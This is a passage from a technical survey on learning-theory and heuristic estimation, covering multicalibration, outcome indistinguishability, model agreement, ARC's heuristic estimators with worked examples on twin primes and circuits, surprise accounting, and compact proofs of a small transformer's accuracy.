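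Computation is often a tighter limit than the number of examples. The 2009 proof repeatedly picks a test that h fails, but it includes no method for finding one. Trying every class takes time proportional to |C|, while the number of examples needed grows only with log |C|. If C consists of the classes that 100-bit programs can recognise, log₂|C| is at most 100, but there may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ classes to try.

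A cleverer search helps for some collections but not in general. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts the data somewhat better than chance when some rule in a given collection is known to do so. The rule found may predict less well than the one known to exist. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method takes time at least |C|ᵗ for some collections C, where t > 0 is a constant. A small multicalibrated predictor may therefore exist even though nobody can find it with the computation available.

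### When the tester can question the predictor

So far the tests have looked at inputs and outputs, and at most at the prediction for the same input. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what happens when testers learn more about the predictor. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board sees a patient's file with an outcome, which is either what really happened or a coin toss with the predicted probability. A predictor has *outcome indistinguishability* if no permitted test accepts the two kinds of file with probabilities that differ by more than ε. There are four levels, depending on what else the board may see:

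| Level | What the tester sees besides the file and outcome | Size of predictor that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| no access | nothing | s/ε² |
| sample access | the prediction for this patient | s/ε² |
| oracle access | predictions for up to q inputs of the tester's choice | s·q^(c/ε²) |
| code access | the predictor's full program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

Here s is the size of the tests, d is the number of bits in an input, and c is a constant that may differ between rows. In the last row, the tests may grow as a fixed power of d plus the length of the program. For a closely related collection of classes, the first level is equivalent to having the right average in every class, and the second is equivalent to multicalibration.

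The construction is the same at every level. Whenever the predictor fails a test, the construction uses that test to correct it. At the upper two levels the tests refer to the predictor, which changes with each correction. Running each test on the current version is enough, because the true probabilities pass every test at every stage, so each correction still moves the predictor towards them.

The difference is in the predictor's size. With oracle access, a test that uses q predictions has to contain q copies of the current predictor, and the next predictor contains that test, so each correction multiplies the size by about q. With two predictions per test and 100 corrections, the final predictor contains about 10³⁰ copies of the initial one. With code access, a longer program also permits larger tests, which make the next program longer still, so the size grows double exponentially.

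Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that some of this growth is unavoidable. Their example uses *cliques*, sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. To count the cliques of four points, one can count the triangles among each point's neighbours, add the results and divide by four, since each clique is counted once for each of its points. More generally, one can count the cliques of size k in a network of n points by making n counts of cliques of size k − 1.

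Suppose g takes a network and a clique size up to some k, and returns one bit derived from the number of cliques of that size. A tester can check the predictor on triangles directly. If it is right about triangles, the tester can use its answers to check it on cliques of four, then use those answers to check it on cliques of five, and so on. Another technique corrects for occasional wrong answers. Each check takes time on the order of n³, apart from logarithmic factors. But a predictor that passes them all has to be right for cliques of size k, and researchers believe that the time needed to count these grows as n to a power proportional to k.

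If that belief is correct, even tests that take little computation can force a predictor to use nearly as much computation as the exact calculation. Limiting the testers' computation then no longer excludes the exact calculation. It does at the lower two levels, because a tester there cannot use the predictor's answers on other inputs. The clique function is a special construction, so this doesn't show that predictors that take little computation usually fail at the upper levels. Dwork and colleagues conclude from the difference between levels that if courts use an algorithm to score defendants, its auditors should at least be able to query it on cases of their choice, because a list of past predictions permits only weaker tests.

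### When two passing predictors disagree

Two predictors can pass the same tests and still disagree about a particular case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a simple example: a predictor that always returns the overall average is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that returns the true probability in each case. Adding classes to the tests rules out many such pairs, but some remain unless each class contains a single case.

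Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe disagreement between two models' predictions as a new form of the reference class problem. They show that the disagreement cannot be both large and common once people compare the models. If two models differ by more than 0.2 on 10% of cases, one of them gives the higher estimate in at least half of those cases, or at least 5% of all cases. In this class, the models' average predictions differ by more than 0.2, so at least one average is off by more than 0.1. Measuring the actual frequency in the class shows which one.

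Shifting the wrong model's predictions by the size of its error then lowers its mean squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The two models' mean squared errors add up to at most 2 at the start, so after at most 4,000 corrections the models' predictions differ by more than 0.2 on fewer than 10% of cases. The procedure needs a modest amount of data, which does not depend on how complicated the models are.

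Both models may have been multicalibrated at the start. The class that showed one of them to be wrong was not in the original collection, because recognising its members requires running both models and comparing the results. Having a second model in effect adds a new feasible class. Kosoy's estimators nearly agree from the beginning because the difference between two polynomial-time estimators is itself a polynomial-time test. This argument fails for tests of a fixed size s, since the predictors may be larger than the tests.

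Forecasters can also agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which it rains each day with probability 1/2 to one in which God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. Nobody can distinguish these worlds using records of rain, and in both, two forecasters who always say 1/2 agree perfectly. But if a third forecaster predicts the rain correctly, the other two have to admit that their model was wrong.

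Two models may also agree to within 1% for 99% of people but disagree by more about Kasey, who belongs to the other 1%. Roth and colleagues reply that such people are few, so more effort can go into each case, for example by asking a panel of experts. For a program, a simple version of this policy is to run the program itself on the inputs where two low-compute predictors disagree.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, ask when two models agree without any such procedure, simply because people trained them in the same way on separate samples. Let D be the average squared difference between the predictions of models f₁ and f₂, and let f̄ be the average of the two models. Then

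D = 2·(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2·MSE(f̄)),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The average of two neural networks of size n is a network of size 2n. So if both models are close to the best for their size, they can disagree only to the extent that a network of twice the size would be better. For example, if the best error is 0.20 at size n and 0.19 at size 2n, then D is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.2 between predictions.

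The result assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network of the given size, which is hard to guarantee. But it needs no assumption about g, and anyone can use held-out data to estimate how much doubling the network's size lowers the error. Because the error is between 0 and 1, at most 100 doublings can each lower it by more than 0.01. In the worst case, though, the network might have to grow about 2¹⁰⁰ times larger before doubling stops helping by that much.

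Predictions can be poor even when doubling brings only a small gain. Eaton and colleagues describe *stacking*, which means training many models separately and then finding their best weighted combination. Suppose one model in a million is perfect and the rest are useless. Two stacks of 100 models will almost certainly agree, and so will two stacks of 200, because none of them is likely to contain a perfect model. A stack of several million probably would contain one, and would then predict every case correctly.

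## Heuristic estimators and partly examined computations, 2022

Multicalibrated predictors, BenfordLearner and the traders in a logical inductor all learn frequencies from cases with known outcomes. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley proposed estimating a quantity from its definition instead. Number theorists already do this when they predict how many primes of a given kind there are, long before anyone can prove the answer.

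The proposal starts from proof checkers, programs that take a statement and a supposed proof and report whether the proof is valid. A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program G that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ and returns a number, G(X | π₁, …, πₘ), as its best guess at X in light of those arguments. A proof checker reports nothing useful about a statement until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator returns a guess even with no arguments, and each new argument can change that guess. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because none of them need be conclusive. If Alice has a reason to think X is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimate should take account of both. Researchers also call these arguments *explanations*, especially when the value of X would otherwise be surprising.

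### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, and the same is true of the number two higher, but nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime. The *presumption of independence* is the default of multiplying the probabilities of two events when one knows nothing about how they are related. Similarly, for two quantities X and Y, one estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The default probability for a twin prime pair at x is therefore 1/(ln x)². Summing this over every x up to 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs.

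Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x is a prime above 3, its remainder when divided by 3 is 1 or 2, and if it is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with 2/3 for an arbitrary number, and the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. Larger primes give smaller corrections of the same kind.

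| Relations between x and x + 2 that the estimate uses | Factor | Estimated pairs up to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 333,500 |
| division by 2 | 2 | 667,000 |
| division by 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 500,300 |
| division by 2, 3 and 5 | 1.41 | 469,000 |
| division by every prime | 1.32 | 440,400 |

The true number is 440,312, so the argument about division by 2, though valid, makes the estimate less accurate. Christiano and colleagues expect this of any reasonable estimator, and think that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

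*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* distinguishes two reasons a heuristic estimate may be wrong: chance and an overlooked relation. If we presume independence, we would expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The same presumption applied to pairs of the form x and x + 1 gives infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic probability accounts only for chance, so even a probability of 1 can be revised when someone notices a relation like this.

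A missing relation can change an estimate greatly. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, in which each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Filling each block correctly and treating only the rows and columns as independent gives about 15,000, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

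Most of the remaining error comes from overlooking a dependence between rows, and likewise between columns. Three blocks side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows running through them are valid, the third must be too. There are 948,109,639,680 ways to fill three such blocks with valid rows, and the same number for three stacked blocks with valid columns. Using these exact counts, and assuming only that rows and columns are independent once the blocks are valid, gives an estimate of 948,109,639,680⁶ / (9!)⁹, or 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.2% of the exact count.

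### Six properties that no known estimator has

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that they want a heuristic estimator to have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone who has a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
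- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- The estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y, unless some argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities.

An estimator can easily break these rules by accident. Suppose it returns the midpoint of whatever range the arguments prove. Let A and B be complicated computations, and suppose we can prove only that each returns 0 or 1. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is then equal to 1 and the rest are 0, so the four add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each as 1/2, for a total of 2, while the presumption of independence estimates each as 1/4, for the correct total of 1.

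In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and in 2025 Wu still regarded both the list of properties and the construction of an estimator as unfinished. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for circuits that has the second and third properties. The algorithm collects every linear relation that the arguments prove, then finds a set of estimates that satisfies them all. But Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) that uninformative arguments change its estimates. They looked for a further condition that would exclude such behaviour, starting from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but found no formal version that satisfied them. Another candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks relations among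 three or more quantities and has every property except respect for proofs.

### Narrowing a class by argument

Neyman's estimate for logical formulas combines averages from several reference classes. The formulas join clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" with "and", and the task is to estimate the share of inputs that make a formula true. Suppose one knows which variables appear in each clause, but not which of them have a "not" in front. A three-variable clause is false for one of its eight settings, so the average share over all formulas with k clauses and this layout is (7/8)ᵏ. Learning where the "not"s fall on a single variable narrows the class to formulas that agree with the given one on that variable, and the average over this class is also easy to compute. Neyman does this for each variable separately and adds all the resulting changes to the starting estimate of (7/8)ᵏ.

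For the formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄)", the starting estimate is (7/8)², or 0.766. Looking at x₁ alone lowers it to 0.750, looking at x₂ alone raises it to 0.781, and the other two variables make no difference because each appears only once. The two changes cancel, so the combined estimate is again 0.766, while the true share of inputs that satisfy the formula is 0.75. The method does much better overall. In a sample of 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, it explained 78% of the variance in the true shares without running any formula on any input. However, its estimates can fall below 0 or above 1.

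The members of these classes are computations rather than inputs, and using the classes doesn't require counting outcomes among earlier cases. The estimator can narrow the class only as far as the structural facts it has received allow. If x₁ doesn't appear in any argument, the estimator uses the class that leaves x₁ unspecified, even though looking up its value would take no time.

This also removes the pressure towards the singleton class. Neyman notes that G's estimate of a circuit's output on a particular input x need not equal the true output C(x), even though running the circuit is easy. G only has to take full account of the arguments it receives, not look for others. If those arguments include a run of the three-bit circuit on 100, the estimate for that input is 1; otherwise it can be something else. The budget therefore has to cover the search for good arguments as well as the time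 G takes to process them, and Wu warns that the search may be hard even though G is fast.

Christiano and colleagues criticize earlier theories of logical uncertainty for leaving out this kind of reasoning. A logical inductor would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture (that there are infinitely many twin primes) when given the density argument above. It would rely on such arguments only after they had predicted other sentences well. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument itself the first time it receives it.

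The complaint is accurate, but mathematicians are in much the same position as the inductor. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians' confidence in the presumption of independence rests largely on its record. They want to write down what a successful learner would have learned. As for the record, they sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn that their own bias may have affected the figure.

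Two equations show the presumption of independence at its best and worst. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption predicts infinitely many, thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution has d = 422,481. For a³ + b³ = c³ the presumption also predicts infinitely many solutions, about three of them with numbers up to a million, but there are none. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. Noticing this lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found the formula centuries before they proved Fermat's last theorem, but it is far from obvious.

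### Running the circuit on some of its inputs

Running a circuit on a few inputs gives information about its average output, and there are two ways to use this information. An *inductive estimate* generalises from the observed cases to the others, as sampling does. A *deductive estimate* uses the structure of the computation. Christiano and colleagues picture a chain in which the circuit's definition determines general facts about it, which in turn determine its outputs. Deduction follows the chain forwards. Sampling means starting from some of the outputs, inferring that something about the circuit makes 1s common, and using that to predict the remaining outputs.

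In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each calculated digit then changes the estimate only by its difference from 4.5. The digit for √101 is 5, so the estimate rises to 90.5. The next three digits are 4, 1 and 9, which bring it to 91, and after all twenty it equals the true sum of 78. Extrapolating from the average of the first four digits would instead give 95.

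Wu applies the same reasoning to a circuit with n input bits. With no arguments, the estimated average output is 1/2. Suppose the estimator then receives the outputs y₁, …, y₁₀₀ on 100 different inputs. A deductive estimator should return

(½ · (2ⁿ − 100) + y₁ + … + y₁₀₀) / 2ⁿ,

because it now knows 100 of the 2ⁿ outputs and has learned nothing about the rest. If all 100 outputs are 1, this equals 1/2 + 50/2ⁿ.

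| Input bits | Possible inputs | Deductive estimate | Sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 0.891 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.549 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.50005 | 1 |

Sampling gives a good answer here if the inputs were drawn at random. If the true average were 0.95 or less, the chance of getting 1 on all 100 inputs would be at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This holds for every circuit, including one deliberately scrambled to hide how it works.

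The deductive estimate doesn't depend on how anyone chose the inputs. Suppose the circuit returns its first bit, and somebody has tried 100 inputs that all start with 1. The true average is 1/2, but extrapolating from the outputs gives 1. The 100 outputs are 100 terms in a sum of 2ⁿ terms, and no argument so far has connected them with the others. For a different circuit, a short argument could connect all the terms. If the last gate is an OR and one of the values fed into it is always 1, then every output is 1, and an estimator given a proof of this should change its estimate from 1/2 to 1 without using any outputs.

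Still, anyone who kept betting at even odds after 100 random inputs had all given 1 would soon lose their money. Christiano and colleagues consider 1,000 such samples much more convincing than a heuristic argument that the average is near 1, since no overlooked relation could undermine the samples. They expect realistic reasoning to combine both kinds of estimate, but they study the deductive kind separately because it seems simpler and less is known about it. The figure of 1/2 therefore reflects how much of the circuit's behaviour the arguments account for, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast when samples are available.

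Banning randomness is not enough to separate deductive estimators from those that generalise from cases. Wu points out that a program can choose its sample with a fixed formula whose results look random, so it is deterministic but still generalises from cases. A deductive estimator can also use runs of the circuit. If the runs cover every input, it returns the exact average, and Christiano and colleagues count this calculation as a valid explanation, though a bad one because it is so long.

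### Tracking means, then covariances

For a circuit, the simplest deductive method is to go through the gates in order and estimate how often each returns 1, treating the values that enter a gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues used this method to estimate 30/64 for the three-bit circuit, whose true average is 2/8. The last gate is an XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ. Its inputs come from two AND gates, each of which returns 1 with probability 3/8. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64 that they differ. This is too high because the AND gates share an input, so their outputs match more often than independent ones would.

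One can build a circuit of this kind by letting the first AND gate return 1 when "z₁ or z₂" holds and z₁ differs from z₃, and the second when "z₂ or z₃" holds and z₁ differs from z₃. The average output is then 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the probability that both AND gates return 1. Only that probability is in doubt, and each further relation changes it:

| Relations that the estimate uses | Probability that both AND gates return 1 | Estimated average output |
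|---|---|---|
| none | 9/64 | 30/64 |
| both AND gates check whether z₁ and z₃ differ | 18/64 | 12/64 |
| both "or" conditions also read z₂ | 20/64 | 8/64 |
| when z₁ and z₃ differ, both "or" conditions hold only if z₂ is 1 | 16/64 | 16/64 |

Christiano and colleagues give a systematic version of this for circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their first method, *mean propagation*, adds the means at each addition and multiplies them at each multiplication. Only multiplication can introduce error. For example, if z is an input, the method estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

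*Covariance propagation* also tracks how each pair of values varies together. The covariance of X and Y is the mean of XY minus the product of their means, so the mean of a product is exactly

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The method then needs the covariance of XY with every other value W in the circuit, which depends on how all three vary together. It has no information about that, so it assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

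Cov(XY, W) = E[X]·Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]·Cov(X, W).

This extends the presumption of independence from pairs to triples, since it amounts to assuming that three values have no relations beyond those between pairs.

In the circuit (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂), the two factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation returns 0. The true mean is 1, because both factors contain z₂. Covariance propagation finds this in three steps. The covariance of z₂ with itself is 1, so its covariance with 1 + z₂ is also 1, and therefore the covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂ is 1.

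The circuit has six values, counting the inputs, the constant and the result, so it has 21 variances and covariances. Only these three affected the answer. In *sparse covariance propagation*, the explanation π is a list of the pairs to track, and the method sets every other covariance to 0. Two explanations are easy to combine, because the method can track all the pairs in either list.

| Method | What it tracks | Running time for n gates | Steps for a million gates, roughly |
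|---|---|---|---|
| mean propagation | every mean | proportional to n | 1 million |
| covariance propagation | every mean and every pair | proportional to n² | 1 trillion |
| sparse covariance propagation | every mean and the pairs in π | proportional to n plus the length of π | 4 million, if π lists 3 million pairs |

Evaluating a circuit of n gates once takes about n steps, so covariance propagation on a million gates takes about as long as evaluating the circuit a million times. With the sparse method, whoever writes the explanation chooses which pairs the computation covers. If those pairs are the important ones, the estimate is nearly as good as the full method's, with a tiny fraction of the work. Christiano and colleagues found covariance propagation much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. However, they could not prove that it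 is better in general, and it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse than guessing 0.

Wu adapts covariance propagation to neural networks whose layers alternate between a linear step and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. A linear step turns a list of values x into Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a list of constants. If the values have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the new means are Aμ + b and the new covariances are AΣAᵀ, both exact. The ReLU is where the approximation enters. Its outputs no longer follow a normal distribution, but the method keeps their means and covariances and treats them as normal in the next layer. For a single normal value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

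μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. One of Wu's examples is a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard normal x. The formula gives a mean of about 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵. A sampler would see nothing but zeros until it had drawn roughly 10²³ inputs.

### Negative variances

Setting the untracked covariances to 0 can produce impossible results. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but the explanation omits the pair X and Z. The variance of X − 2Y + Z is

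6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2·Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2·Cov(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance to 0 gives a variance estimate of −1.2. A variance is the average of a square and can't be negative, so the method violates respect for proofs.

The default causes the problem here. X and Z are both closely tied to Y, so they must also be closely tied to each other, and any covariance below 0.62 is inconsistent with the two known ones. A better default is to presume that X and Z are independent given Y, which makes the missing covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the estimated variance 0.42. The same idea works for a chain y₁ to y₅ in which each value has variance 1 and neighbours have covariance 0.9. Setting the other covariances to 0 gives −2.2 for the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, while using 0.9ᵏ for values k places apart gives about 1.06.

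When the tracked pairs form a chain or a tree, this repair takes time proportional to the number of values. For other patterns, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair as fast as the sparse method. Tracking every pair avoids the problem, but the time then grows as n² again. Replacing negative estimates with 0 is fast, but it requires assuming that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones, and a simple version also breaks the rule that the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates.

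In 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for solving either of two versions of this problem. Both versions give m entries of an n × n covariance matrix. The first question was whether a program can tell, in time roughly proportional to nm, if any choice of the missing entries avoids negative variances. The second was whether it can find such a choice when the known entries come from a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, which guarantees that one exists. Nobody sent in a complete solution, and ARC concluded that the problems were hard and probably had no simple answer.

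*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) gives solutions whose running time grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so each further decimal place multiplies the time by a constant factor. ARC had wanted the time to grow only with the number of decimal places.

A result by Neyman suggested that the requirement was too strong. If an argument proves that f(x) is at least 0 for every x, one would like the estimate of f(x) to be at least 0 for every x as well. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, Neyman's result shows that no fast estimator can guarantee this along with the other properties ARC wants, unless P = PP. Hardly any complexity theorist believes that P = PP, which would imply that a fast program can decide whether a circuit returns 1 on more than half of its inputs.

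ARC therefore settled for a weaker requirement, that the estimator respect a proof about a particular x once it has received that proof. For covariances, an estimator may return −1.2 for the variance of X − 2Y + Z until it receives the one-line proof that the average of a square is never negative. It must then revise its estimate of the missing covariance so that this variance is at least 0, but its variance estimate for some other combination of X, Y and Z may still be negative without anyone having noticed.

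## Scoring explanations by length and remaining surprise, 2022 to 2026

Running a circuit on every possible input can prove that it always returns 1, but can still leave people wondering why. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues considered this exhaustive check a valid but bad explanation, arguing that it leaves the puzzle as it was. The puzzle is why all 2ⁿ outputs of a circuit with n input bits are 1. The check has 2ⁿ steps and doesn't explain why they all come out right, so it leaves as many coincidences as before.

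On this view explanations can be better or worse, and Christiano and colleagues sketched a score for them. If π is an explanation of a fact φ, its score is

log P(φ | π) − |π|,

where P(φ | π) is the probability that a heuristic estimator gives to φ after receiving π, and |π| is the length of π. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is minus the number of bits of surprise that remain. A fact with probability 1/8, for example, carries three bits of surprise, as much as three heads in a row.

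Take a circuit with 20 input bits that always returns 1. It has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If each output is a coin toss as far as anyone knows, the probability that they are all 1 is 2 to the power −1,048,576. Suppose that the circuit consists of two halves of 100 gates each, and that its last gate returns 1 when the halves agree. A short argument could then go through the halves and point out that each gate in one has an exact copy in the other. Counting each run, or each matched pair of gates, as one step of length 1, the scores are:

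| Argument | Length | Surprise that remains, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,048,576 | −1,048,576 |
| run half of the inputs | 524,288 | 524,288 | −1,048,576 |
| run every input | 1,048,576 | 0 | −1,048,576 |
| match the halves gate by gate | 100 | 0 | −100 |

Each run removes one bit of surprise and adds one step, so no number of runs improves the score. Counting a run as one step favors the exhaustive check, because each run goes through 201 gates.

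Christiano and colleagues did not think this exact formula could be right, because length is a crude measure of how surprising an argument is. Some steps could have turned out otherwise, such as "gate 57 is an AND in both halves", while others could not, such as "two gates of the same type with the same inputs have the same output". A long calculation made up only of steps of the second kind contains no coincidences, but the formula penalises it for every line. The formula also counts the claim that two unrelated 50-digit numbers are equal as a single step, although this is a coincidence of about 166 bits.

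### Counting coincidences instead of steps

Jacob Hilton described *surprise accounting* in 2024 in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise of the fact given the explanation, both in bits. The first part counts only the coincidences in the explanation, which one estimates by asking how often something in it worked out for no apparent reason, or how many free parameters it has.

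Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves that read the same inputs, and a last gate that combines them. The gates look random, but the circuit returns 1 on all 256 inputs. Three observations, added one after another, explain this:

| Observations so far | Surprise of the explanation | Estimated chance of a 1 on each input | Surprise that remains | Total |
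|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| the last gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 0.781 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The first observation, that the last gate is an OR, takes one bit to state because the gate could equally well have been an AND. An OR gate returns 1 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the chance of a 1 rises to 0.75.

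The second observation covers 15 pairs of wires. At the inputs, a wire in one half has a NOT gate exactly when its partner in the other half does not, so the two halves start with opposite values. Further along, partners either both have a NOT gate or both lack one. If we know nothing about the ANDs and ORs, this opposition weakens by half at each layer, because two partner gates preserve it if they are different types and destroy it if they are the same type. At the last gate the correlation is only −1/8. The observation adds 15 bits to the explanation's length and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, a net gain of only 0.08 bits.

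The third observation adds seven bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates, and removes all the remaining surprise. "Not a, or not b" is true exactly when "a and b" is false, so swapping a circuit's ANDs and ORs and negating its inputs negates its output. The two halves of the circuit are related in this way, so their outputs are opposite and one of them must be 1.

Hilton built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its negation, so there is probably no better explanation to find. More generally, if the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the fact, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

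The same accounting applies to a network that has memorised a list of facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of the network's behaviour unless some general rule has a lower total surprise. So for a function with no structure, a list of all its values is as good an explanation as any.

Surprise accounting also depends on the choice of reference class. It counts one bit for the OR gate by assuming that the circuit comes from a class in which a coin toss decides whether each gate is AND or OR. If the gate were equally likely to be any of the 16 functions of two bits, it would count as four bits. The circuit doesn't determine which class is right, so a total of 23 bits means little without a stated class.

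### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Comparing explanations of a trained network is harder, because nobody knows in advance what structure it has. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from different random starting points. Each was trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

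Gross and colleagues examined the weights and worked out how the networks do this. A transformer gives each number in the input a share of its attention, and in these networks the share grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1. The network then copies whatever it attends to. Given the input 12, 50, 7, 31, it puts nearly all its attention on 50, so it returns 50.

The next step was to turn this account into proofs. Each proof uses a program that reads the weights and returns a figure that provably cannot exceed the network's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps that the program takes. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, including these:

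| Proof strategy | Operations, roughly | Accuracy that it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| consider the numbers two at a time and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| as above, with a simplified description of how the network allocates attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

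The second strategy works because attention averages over the numbers in the input. For example, the network must be right on the input 10, 25, 40, 31 if it is right on every input that uses at most three of these numbers, has 40 as its largest number and ends in 31. The proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one. It guarantees less because it counts an input as a failure whenever one of these related inputs fails.

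Shorter proofs have to make more worst-case assumptions, and the result depends on how well they use the structure. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where f = −10y, g = 10y + z, y is 0 or 1, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding the separate minimums gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, but this sets y to 1 in f and 0 in g. If we first move the 10y from g to f, it cancels the −10y and we get the correct minimum, −0.1. Without this step, the third strategy takes about as many operations but guarantees only 34.9%.

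Gross and colleagues also counted the free parameters each proof leaves unexplained, which are much like the free parameters in surprise accounting. The exhaustive check leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer on each input. The strategy with at most three different numbers leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. So proofs that used more of the account of how the network works were generally shorter. Among proofs of the same kind and similar length, guarantees also tended to be better for networks that fitted the account more closely.

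The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. The network computes attention by multiplying four matrices. Replacing each matrix with its single strongest pattern leaves four small errors, which hardly matter when they combine in the actual network. But a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

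The Alignment Research Center, which funded the experiments, concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. It proposes presuming that the errors are independent instead. Wu's heuristic estimator for the same network roughly follows the proof with at most three different numbers, but approximates the errors where the proof bounds them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did, but unlike the guarantees, they can be too high. Both results concern one-layer networks on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues say that their proofs produced no new kind of insight into it.

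### Length, time to use and time to find

In these experiments, a proof's length is also the time needed to check it, because Gross and colleagues count every step the program takes. If they counted only the text of the instructions, "run every input" would be one of the shortest proofs. It would also score very well under the 2022 formula, since it is three words long and leaves no surprise. This exhaustive check is a bad explanation only if its length includes the steps of carrying it out.

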